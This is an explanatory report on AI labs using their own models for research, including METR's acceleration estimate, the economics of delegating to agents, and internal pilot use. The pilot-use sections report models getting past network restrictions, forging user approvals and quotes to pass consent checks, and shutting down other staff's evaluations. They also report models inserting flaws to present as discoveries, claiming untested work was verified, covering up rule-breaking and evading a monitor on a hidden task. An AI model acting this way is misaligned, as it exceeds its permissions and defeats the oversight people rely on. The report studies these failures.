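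METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the performance of released and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

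The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI alone would make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, contributing about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. But no one can observe what Anthropic would have achieved in 2026 without Claude, so the share is a judgement by people who had seen the evidence, and METR called it substantially uncertain.

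The estimate of 1.9 also depends on the method of calculation. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. According to METR, this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later improvement look steeper than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR settled on "around twice" overall but said that it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

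All of this applies to tasks with clear goals and checkable answers. Anthropic's models may be improving more slowly at choosing research directions or noticing that an experiment addresses the wrong question, and benchmarks would barely show it. An index of capabilities is still a more direct measure of research acceleration than agent hours or lines of code, because capabilities are what the research is supposed to produce.

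By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of all the company's research and development work in August. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision, and longer tasks count for more. The share was below 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. The calculation relies partly on ratings by Claude, so the model helps to assess its own contribution. The 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate for delegated tasks.

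### What Anthropic redacted, and its own threshold

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible, since a detailed account of what made research faster would be valuable to a rival. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw everything might not have agreed with METR.

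METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

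The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which includes an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

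Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration, and Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It therefore accepted the consequence of METR's doubts without conceding that its August judgement was wrong.

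## How much unreliability do internal users accept?

OpenAI's researchers keep giving agents more work, even though the agents fail or need help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. This can be sensible, depending on how serious a failure is and whether the person who delegated the task notices it.

### The arithmetic of delegation

The expected gain *G* from handing a task to an agent is:

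*G* = *pB* − *r* − *k* − *dF* − *uL*

Whatever the outcome, the user pays *r* to run the agent and *k* to check its work. With probability *p*, the agent succeeds and the user gets work worth *B*. With probability *d*, the agent fails, the user catches the failure and pays *F* to clean it up. With probability *u*, the agent fails and nobody catches it, so the user suffers a loss *L*, which is usually larger than *F*. The three probabilities add up to one.

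The values below describe two people who give the same task to the same agent. All are illustrative except OpenAI's 46% success rate, which comes from real data.

| | Expert insider | Outside buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*p*) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Chance of a caught failure (*d*) | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Chance of an uncaught failure (*u*) | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Value of the work (*B*) | $600 | $600 |
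| Running cost (*r*) | $50 | $50 |
| Checking cost (*k*) | $60 | $60 |
| Clean-up cost (*F*) | $40 | $100 |
| Loss from an uncaught failure (*L*) | $500 | $1,000 |
| **Expected gain (*G*)** | **$126** | **−$68** |

The sum for the insider is $276 − $50 − $60 − $20 − $20 = $126. For the outside buyer, it is $276 − $50 − $60 − $34 − $200 = −$68. The last term accounts for nearly all of the difference. Out of 100 tasks, the insider accepts 50 results as good, of which four (8%) are wrong. The buyer accepts 66, of which 20 (30%) are wrong.

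The insider would also keep delegating at a much lower success rate than the buyer. If each keeps catching the same share of failures, the insider breaks even when the agent succeeds 27% of the time, while the buyer needs 53%. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would therefore be worth using inside the lab but not for this buyer.

### Why failures cost less inside a lab

The insider's most valuable advantage in this example is skill at checking. If the buyer caught as many failures as the insider but still paid its own higher costs for each one, its $68 loss would become a $76 gain. If it had the insider's lower costs but still missed failures in 20% of tasks, it would gain $52.

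Spotting a bad suggestion from a model takes experience. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) quotes a security engineer who described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. A less experienced user might have accepted it.

Retrying each caught failure once also adds $63 (half of $126) to the insider's expected gain, if the second attempt has the same odds as the first. The odds will often be worse, because a task the agent has already failed is probably a hard one. The buyer loses money on the first attempt and would expect to lose money on the second as well.

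An insider may also know the people who build the model. When an agent keeps misreading files, a customer can report the problem and wait, but an engineer at the lab can ask a colleague whether the fault lies in the model, the tools around it or the instructions, and perhaps get it fixed that week. This makes the failure easier to clean up and less likely to recur.

Finally, the work may be worth more to a lab, because it can speed up development of the next model. If that raised the value of the task from $600 to $900, the expected gain would rise by $138, which would turn the outside buyer's loss into a gain of $70 with no improvement in checking.

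### When one error is expensive

The insider's gain of $126 disappears if an uncaught failure costs more than $3,650. Many mistakes in training a large model would cost more than that. Suppose the agent changes the code for a training run on 1,000 chips, which cost $3 an hour each. If the change stops the model from learning properly and nobody notices for three days, the lab wastes $216,000. With the other values unchanged, delegating the task would make sense only if the chance of such a failure were below about 1 in 1,500, but the insider in the example misses a failure in 1 in 25 tasks.

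People at least notice crashes, as they did with Windows NT. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimated that it would normally take two to three days. The incident was serious, but fixing it was a good task to delegate because the engineer could easily tell whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

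Corrupted results are harder to notice. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked AI models to do work that Epoch AI normally gives to its staff, including running a small pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set those models' output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If researchers at a lab believed a result like this, they might drop a good idea or spend weeks following up a false one, even if the original experiment cost only a few hundred dollars.

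### What Anthropic's engineers delegate

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it.

That figure is rough. Anthropic's questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, used bands of 20 percentage points for questions like this, so people who could delegate nothing and people who could delegate almost a fifth of their work would choose the same answer. Some respondents may also have counted only work that needed no checking, while others included work that needed a quick look.

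The interviews are more useful for understanding how much unreliability people accept, because they explain which tasks people delegated. Their reasons fit the formula closely:

- **Cheap checking.** One person praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".
- **Small losses.** Throwaway code for debugging or research went straight to Claude, while one engineer kept conceptually difficult problems.
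- **Tedious work.** Respondents said that they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of the work that Claude helped with. Getting rid of a boring task is worth more than the time it saves.
- **Enough work to justify the effort.** One engineer rarely bothered with Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Another complained about having to explain how the team's code worked before Claude could start.

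Staff were willing to use an unreliable model for much of the day, but they chose tasks on which its mistakes would do little harm or be easy to spot. They generally kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation.

Even experts lost time to Claude's mistakes. Most respondents reported saving time overall, but some spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to debug its code, clean up after it and work out what it had done in code they hadn't written. Anthropic suspected that the people who saved time gave Claude work they could check quickly.

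The survey has weaknesses. About half the responses came from posts in internal Slack channels, and the rest came from directly contacting 207 employees, 31% of whom replied. The answers were not anonymous, so employees might have hesitated to criticise their employer's main product. This makes the reported 50% productivity gain less convincing, but it makes the low figure for full delegation more convincing, since respondents had no obvious reason to understate it.

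### Less time to check

The best models that staff could use during the survey were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now far behind current models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counts a session as successful if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. For a year, staff had also been correcting Claude and taking over from it less often.

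People may correct an agent less often because it makes fewer mistakes or because they check its work less closely. Both may have happened at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Dominguez (2026) explains in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that the study used personnel records, agent logs, calendars, Slack conversations and 17 interviews, so it relied less on people's memories than the 2025 survey did.

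Careful checking now takes too much time to apply to everything. Employees who read all the output would catch more failures but lose much of the time that agents save them. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees had instead turned to "meta-work", such as building tools to see what their agents were doing. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the share of work spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. An employee with several agents waiting has a strong reason to approve the next step quickly.

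So far, there is little sign that this has made the code worse. According to the same summary, Anthropic's staff deleted or reverted agent-written code at the same rate as human-written code. This is encouraging, because people usually revert code when they find something wrong with it. But the measure misses faults that nobody has found. Code changes per engineer had also risen about fivefold since December 2025, so at a constant revert rate, each engineer's work would now lead to about five times as many reverts.

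Anthropic also uses Claude to check code before it enters the codebase. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and missed the rest. In the example above, catching a third of the insider's missed failures would be worth only about $6 per task, or about $133 if each missed failure cost $10,000. Automated review is therefore most useful for code in which errors are most expensive.

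### An outside employer's standard

Epoch AI used a stricter test by asking whether a model's work was good enough to replace an employee's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

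These percentages are partial scores, not success rates. In the October version of the test, 65% meant that the work satisfied 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. Hong and colleagues stress that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it. Even when the average score is high, none of the work may be acceptable. For example, a report with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of ten requirements will meet all ten only about 14% of the time.

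The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In the November test, the models also had trouble picking out the key findings in research tasks and rated their own output above better work by people. This bias is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's 76%, which relied on Claude to judge Claude's work.

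Epoch's researchers are experts too, and they caught the models' mistakes. They reached a harsher verdict largely because they were asking whether they could stop doing the task themselves, so the verdict doesn't show that outsiders tolerate less unreliability than lab staff. An Anthropic engineer who gets a flawed draft and repairs it in ten minutes may count that as a good use of Claude. Epoch would count the same draft as a failure, though Hong and colleagues agree that such work can be helpful.

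Epoch also accepts some failures when they are easy to spot and the output is easy to replace, as with a bad chart. It removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Anthropic's engineers seem to follow much the same rule.

### Whether heavy users demand reliability

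There is a good argument that lab staff should be less tolerant than customers, because they use agents all day and suffer from every fault. Suppose the insider in the example delegates ten tasks a day for 200 days a year. Of these 2,000 tasks, the insider catches failures in 1,000, which cost $40,000 to clean up, and misses failures in another 80, which cost a further $40,000. A customer who delegates 20 tasks a year would miss four failures and lose $4,000.

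The insider would gain far more than the customer from a better agent, but would also lose far more by giving up the current one. Over the year, the insider nets $252,000 despite the agent's failures, while the customer loses $1,360. Heavy use makes people want improvements more, but it doesn't raise the success rate below which they would stop using the agent, so a lab's staff can be right to keep using a model they constantly complain about.

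The insider and the outside buyer may also want different improvements. Turning one percentage point of caught failures into successes would gain the insider $6.40 per task, while turning one point of missed failures into caught ones would gain only $4.60. For the buyer, the same changes would be worth $7 and $9. The insider would therefore rather have an agent that succeeds more often, while the buyer would prefer one whose failures are easier to see. But the insider's preference changes once a missed failure costs more than $680, so an insider preparing a long training run should also prefer failures that are easier to see.

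Many people outside the labs are also heavy users. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Surveys don't settle whether staff are more tolerant than customers. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, and the figures imply that roughly half thought AI could handle at least 30% of their tasks. Most Anthropic staff gave a lower estimate in 2025, but theirs was for work they could "fully delegate", which is a stricter standard than "handle", and they were judging older models.

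Heavy users can also demand fixes only for the faults they know about. The insider's 1,000 caught failures and 80 missed ones do the same total harm, but during the year the insider will complain only about the 1,000. Some of the 80 will show up later, perhaps as a strange result in someone else's experiment, and by then it may be hard to tell that an agent caused them.

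## What has internal pilot use revealed about new models?

Before a lab releases a model, its staff usually do real work with a nearly finished version, partly to find its faults. At Anthropic, this pilot use has exposed behaviour that planned tests missed, including Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour. Pilot use is also the main reason the company thinks its models cannot yet replace its researchers.

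### How Anthropic gathers the evidence

Anthropic collects complaints from its staff, but it also searches the records of sessions for problems that nobody reported.

Staff report informally on how a new model behaves. At Anthropic, their most common complaint about the final version of Mythos Preview was that it pushed on with a task when an obstacle should have made it stop and wait for a person. Earlier versions had annoyed staff by writing in jargon that even experts struggled to follow and by referring to requests nobody had made. Some reports were favourable, for instance that the model had become better at questioning wrong conclusions from the agents working under it.

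Informal reports from staff can reveal problems that a test designer might not think to measure, such as prose that is tiring to read. But staff choose what to mention, and their impressions can be wrong. When Anthropic tried to measure behaviour that staff had described in Mythos 5, some of the feedback didn't match the measured trends.

An automated system also reviews logs of internal sessions and flags suspicious behaviour. By June 2026 it covered most of Anthropic's internal traffic, far more material than a planned test could provide, and it doesn't rely on engineers noticing problems. But the traffic includes evaluations as well as ordinary work, so the rates of flagged behaviour don't describe real tasks alone.

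Finally, Anthropic samples sessions for closer study. Experts read some of the transcripts, and Claude reads others and labels the mistakes. These practices predate Mythos Preview. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 already had sections on internal and outside pilot use.

### The 24-hour check

Until Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot as soon as it did well enough on the tests the company runs during training. An early snapshot could then go straight into coding tools that let it act without a person approving every step.

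For the 24-hour review in February, Anthropic kept the model out of these tools and gave access only to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Security staff tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused even under pressure. An AI auditor tested it in simulated situations. In some of these, the team suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting a test, to check whether it was behaving well only because it suspected one. The team also gave it a week's worth of real prompts staff had written for coding agents.

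The team found no evidence that the model was pursuing unwanted goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. But the team found some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

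The check was therefore useful, but Anthropic later admitted that the check had not detected the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use. The company had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

The model had already tried to get past network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes, to download data that would let it shortcut the task, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic had seen this general kind of reward hacking but could not tell how it would carry over to real work.

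### What the check missed

In one case, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, an employee asked for code-related material and the model posted it on a public website, which the employee had not wanted.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. Although the other researchers lost their evaluations, the company was fairly confident after investigating that the model had been trying to finish the user's task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

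The automated review put upper limits on how often several kinds of misbehaviour occurred:

| Behaviour | How often | Seen in the final version? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around restrictions to finish a user's task | Under 0.01% of completions | Yes, to a lesser extent |
| Showing confidential material to staff on web pages that outsiders could reach | Under 0.0002% of completions | Yes |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of completions | No clear case |
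| Trying to manipulate an AI judge into accepting its work | Fewer than 10 cases | No case found |

In one example of dishonesty, early versions told to look for security flaws in a program occasionally inserted a flaw and then presented it as a discovery. This happened only in isolated test copies. Early versions also covered up rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, and Anthropic found no clear case of this in the final version.

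These percentages are easy to misread because a completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during one task. Suppose an agent gets around a restriction in 0.01% of completions and needs 200 completions per task. If the incidents are independent, it will do so at least once in about 2% of tasks. The incidents probably cluster, since an agent that meets an obstacle may try several ways past it. That would make the share of tasks lower than 2%, but it could still be far higher than 0.01%.

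Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times with these incidents in mind, and believes the final version is greatly improved.

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and probably the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. Both can be true because people give a more capable model harder work and more permissions, and supervise it less. If a model misbehaves half as often per task but staff give it six times as many tasks, the number of incidents triples. Each incident may also do more damage.

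### How many trials a rare fault takes

Several things went wrong with the 24-hour check. The AI auditor struggled to simulate very long sessions, the kind that worried Anthropic most. A small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of settings in which the whole staff would use the model. The short deadline also drew attention to blatant failures, but many of the worst behaviours were rare.

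The number of trials needed to find a rare fault is simple to calculate. If the fault occurs with probability *q* in each independent trial, the chance of not seeing it in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For small *q*, this is close to *e* to the power −*qn*. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the chance of missing it has to be 5%, which means that *qn* must equal the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The number of trials needed is therefore:

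*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *q*

By the rule of three, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 completions takes about 30,000 trials to find with 95% confidence. One that occurs twice in a million takes about 1.5 million trials. A check with 10,000 trials would have a 63% chance of finding the more common fault and a 2% chance of finding the rarer one.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the reviewer recognises the fault every time. A reviewer who recognises it half the time needs twice as many trials. The trials also have to include the conditions that bring the fault out. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was most likely to get around restrictions when it lacked access it needed, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. Such problems are common in ordinary office work, but short, tidy tests might never create them, however many are run.

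Internal use tests a model on a large volume of work in messy, real conditions. A company whose agents produce 1.5 million completions a day would encounter a two-in-a-million fault about three times a day. But it would discover the fault only after it occurred on the company's own systems, which the 24-hour check was meant to prevent.

By the same rule, a lab that sees no faults in *n* trials can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. If Anthropic had monitored 500,000 completions from the final version of Mythos Preview and found no clear dishonesty, the true rate could still be as high as six in a million, three times the limit it gave for the earlier versions.

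In September, Anthropic accepted that some behaviours are too rare to describe well with any feasible number of test investigations. It called this an inherent limitation of testing a model by watching its behaviour.

### 886 uses of Claude Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic published a study of more ordinary mistakes. Anthropic had Claude look for problems in a sample of 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5, with one set of instructions for finding clear problems that seemed fixable and another for finding mistakes that a competent employee would not make and that would raise eyebrows among colleagues. Anthropic then grouped similar problems and chose five examples to publish, based on how severe, representative, varied and easy to understand they were.

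It labelled the examples with six recurring patterns:

- treating a safeguard as an obstacle to get around
- making up details
- stating a guess as fact when checking would have been easy
- taking a risky action on the basis of unverified or invented information
- repeating a mistake despite an earlier correction
- ignoring or forgetting a key instruction

The published examples came from these clusters:

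| Mistake | Cases out of 886 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stating an unverified guess as fact | 41 (4.6%) | Claude reported a faulty software release as healthy |
| Reporting work as finished or verified when it wasn't | 16 (1.8%) | Claude said it had fully tested a revenue report, which failed as soon as the user ran it |
| Working around a block | 9 (1.0%) | Claude tried to present its own code as a person's to avoid a second review |
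| Ignoring an instruction or required step | 4 (0.5%) | Claude risked taking over a user's browser during a video meeting |
| Inventing key details | 3 (0.3%) | Claude reported a security problem from a test it had never run |

The five clusters contain 73 cases, or about 8% of the sample, if none overlap. Anthropic gave sizes only for the clusters behind its examples, and Claude was looking for conspicuous mistakes, so this isn't an overall failure rate.

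The faulty release shows how an unverified guess can cause trouble. An employee had just switched on a change to Anthropic's live systems and asked Claude to watch for problems. After about six minutes, Claude reported that the release looked healthy and that error levels had not changed at all. An hour later, it still saw no reason to switch the change off. But it had been searching for only one kind of error, while 77,000 errors of another kind built up under different names.

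Once it was clear that something had gone wrong, Claude estimated that the incident had affected between 37,000 and 54,000 requests, but the real number was around a million. Claude had used a measure that left out requests that ran until the user gave up or a one-hour limit ended them, and these were presumably among the worst affected.

Claude then said the incident had caused a third kind of error. The employee thought this was strange and asked whether it was sure. When Claude checked the times, it found that the alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change went live. It had repeated another agent's claim without noticing that the supposed effect came before the cause. Claude later acknowledged that this was the third time in the review that the employee's doubts had uncovered a real error.

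Any of these checks would have been little trouble compared with an hour of failing requests. Like the expert insider in the earlier example, the employee knew enough to recognise an implausible answer.

The study's main advantage over a benchmark is that the tasks were real and somebody needed the results. But staff chose which tasks to give Claude, so the percentages may not apply to the work they kept for themselves. Anthropic also doesn't describe the sample as random.

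Using Claude to find Claude's mistakes is another weakness. A reviewer may be especially likely to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. It may also be lenient, as Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more generously when told that Claude had written them. If Claude missed half of the unverified guesses, the true number would be 82, or about 9% of the sample.

Anthropic also published some typical sessions, chosen from near the median of transcripts that an AI grader had scored for the value of the work. In one, an engineer asked Claude to translate a set of safety test prompts into six languages. Claude found out why an access key no longer worked, guided the engineer through a solution, ran the translation and updated the documentation. It also overwrote a change from another Claude session and described its code as verified, although it had edited the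 code since the last run. The engineer had to press Claude to run the final version.

Anthropic considered the session largely successful, which seems fair. This suggests that a typical session with Mythos 5 produced useful work and a mistake or two that the user had to catch.

### Fable 5.1

In September, Anthropic reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, still often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored key instructions. Reckless actions had become less common, which Anthropic attributed partly to better alignment and partly to stronger internal controls on potentially destructive commands. Because the model and the controls changed together, pilot use cannot show how much each one helped. A customer without the same controls might see less improvement.

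Monitoring of Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, found several cases of invented approval. In one, the system required the user's explicit consent before a deletion, so the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In another, the model was supposed to count how many alerts in a row had received no human response. It reset the count after claiming that a person, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!"

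Mythos 5 had similarly made up a message from a user confirming a change to an experiment, and then made the change. This fault is serious even when the result is harmless, because approval steps are supposed to let people supervise agents without reading everything, and they fail if the agent can write the approval itself. Other safeguards stopped some attempts. For example, when Fable 5.1 wrote instructions to another agent as though they came from the user, an automatic check blocked the command.

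Anthropic thinks that Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions less often than Mythos 5 did. Readers can't confirm this from the published rates, which are given only as under 0.01% of completions for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1. Even a large improvement, such as a fall from 0.009% to 0.001%, would not show up.

Some faults came to light only when outsiders tested the model. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a weakness in a testing partner's setup to read files that should have been inaccessible. The partner then found in its older records that Fable 5 had done the same. Both companies considered the incident minor, but Anthropic acknowledged that its internal evaluations had missed this and other recent incidents that outside evaluators caught in cybersecurity tests. Staff can run millions of completions without recreating the conditions of an unusual test.

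### What the labs choose to publish

Anthropic decides which findings from pilot use to publish. For Mythos 5, it published five mistakes with session excerpts that let readers judge how bad they were. It described Mythos 5.1's shortcomings in general terms without quoting examples, so readers had to trust its summary that the weaknesses were more modest than in some previous models.

As a partial check, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked whether the alignment section of the card for version 5.1 was fair. Mythos 5 rated the section accurate, but its review included reservations about the company's choice of what to include. In internal discussions, staff had grouped the testing partner's incident with two others that the card did not describe individually. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' permission to describe the other two and considered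 neither as concerning as the one it had reported.

This review gave readers information they would not otherwise have had, but it is a weak form of audit because Anthropic chose the reviewer, trained it and wrote its instructions. When Mythos Preview reviewed the previous card, Anthropic itself thought the published verdict was slightly more favorable than the reviewer's own list of possible concerns justified.

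Pilot use also provides success stories for product launches. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) told customers that the new models had helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that wouldn't have been feasible otherwise. That may well be true, but customers can't tell from a few successes chosen for an announcement how often similar attempts failed.

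Comparing labs is harder still, since they disclose different things. OpenAI's reports on research acceleration give success rates for delegated tasks, while Anthropic's cards give limits on the rate of misbehaviour per completion, so the figures can't show whose model behaves better. Other evidence comes from single episodes, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July or the training error that Google disclosed for Gemini 4 Argon. An episode can prove that a fault exists, but not how common it is in everyday internal use.

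### Staff experience as evidence about safety

Anthropic relies on pilot use partly because models can sometimes recognise a test. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview had privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. Real work should give a better idea of how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. For Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's main reasons to trust its other results was that pilot use hadn't revealed concerning behaviour that was frequent or of a new kind.

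Anthropic made a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.8, but the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, was not sure that pilot testing should count as mitigating this problem. Good behaviour at work is evidence, but mostly about routine tasks. A model that can tell tests from real work might also be able to tell an ordinary coding job from a rare opportunity to do serious harm, and pilot use may contain few such opportunities.

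Staff experience matters even more for deciding whether AI could take over AI research. Under its safety policy, Anthropic assesses, among other things, whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company used to rule this out with a set of research tasks. Mythos 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but one of them, so the results no longer showed whether a model was close to replacing researchers.

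Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace its staff, mainly because they had used the model extensively in their own work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. Anthropic included the mistakes from the 886 uses as supporting evidence.

Internal pilot use is sensible evidence, since benchmarks barely measure research judgement. Someone who keeps catching the model's unverified guesses has good reason to doubt that it could run a project alone.

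But outsiders can't easily check such a judgement. Anthropic conceded that this was true of Mythos Preview because the model did so well on the kinds of tasks that make good formal tests. Staff may also be bad at estimating how much a model helps them. In a survey about Mythos Preview, technical staff estimated an average productivity gain of around fourfold, which METR suspected was too high. Overestimating the gain would make a model look closer to replacing people than it was, so that error doesn't undermine Anthropic's conclusion. But researchers might also make the opposite error and overrate how hard they are to replace.

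The 886 uses are also limited as evidence here because Anthropic published no comparable count for people. Its engineers presumably also state guesses as facts and say they have tested things when they haven't. Even if Claude makes these mistakes more often, a large group of agents that check one another's work might still be able to replace a team. The study shows that Mythos 5 made mistakes a competent employee shouldn't make, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't do the job.

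After an outside assessment, METR cautiously agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that none of the public models METR had evaluated could solve. But the model also misread some subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests, and it relied partly on information from Anthropic.

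Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it did not claim that Claude could replace its staff. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the newest card and titles one part "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.

Anthropic has begun to turn some of its staff's experience into a repeatable test called CoBench. A model receives the company's code, logs, messages and documents as they stood at a past date, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model capable of replacing its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. CoBench scores are easier to compare across models than impressions from daily work, but the test covers only the diagnosis of known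 problems, and an AI model grades the answers.

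## Does automated AI research reward trustworthy models or only checkable output?

A lab that delegates research to agents cannot check everything they do. On one view, this gives the lab a reason to want models it can trust to report honestly, even if it cares only about speed. When an agent reports that an experiment failed, its supervisor can either believe the report or rerun the experiment, and rerunning it loses most of what the lab gained by delegating.

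On the opposing view, a lab can choose between models and train them only on the results it sees, such as tests passed, benchmark scores and the approval of whoever reads the work. So a model that is careless only where nobody looks will score as well as one that is careful everywhere.

These views conflict less than they seem to. A lab may badly want the trustworthy model but be unable to tell which one it is, so a lot depends on how easily it can find out.

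### Two models with the same score

Suppose a lab is choosing between models A and B. It gives each 1,000 research tasks and checks 70% of the results, for instance by running tests on the code. Both models pass 90% of the checked tasks. On the unchecked 30%, A does 95% of the work properly and B only 60%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Checked tasks passed, out of 700 | 630 | 630 |
| Unchecked tasks done properly, out of 300 | 285 | 180 |
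| Unchecked tasks done badly, out of 300 | 15 | 120 |

The lab sees only the top row, so it can't tell the models apart. Suppose B is 10% faster, perhaps because it skips steps that nobody checks. In the time A takes to do 1,000 tasks, B does 1,100 and passes 693 checks, compared with 630 for A, so the lab chooses B. But B has done only 891 tasks properly, compared with 915 for A, and the lab believes 132 bad results from B and only 15 from A.

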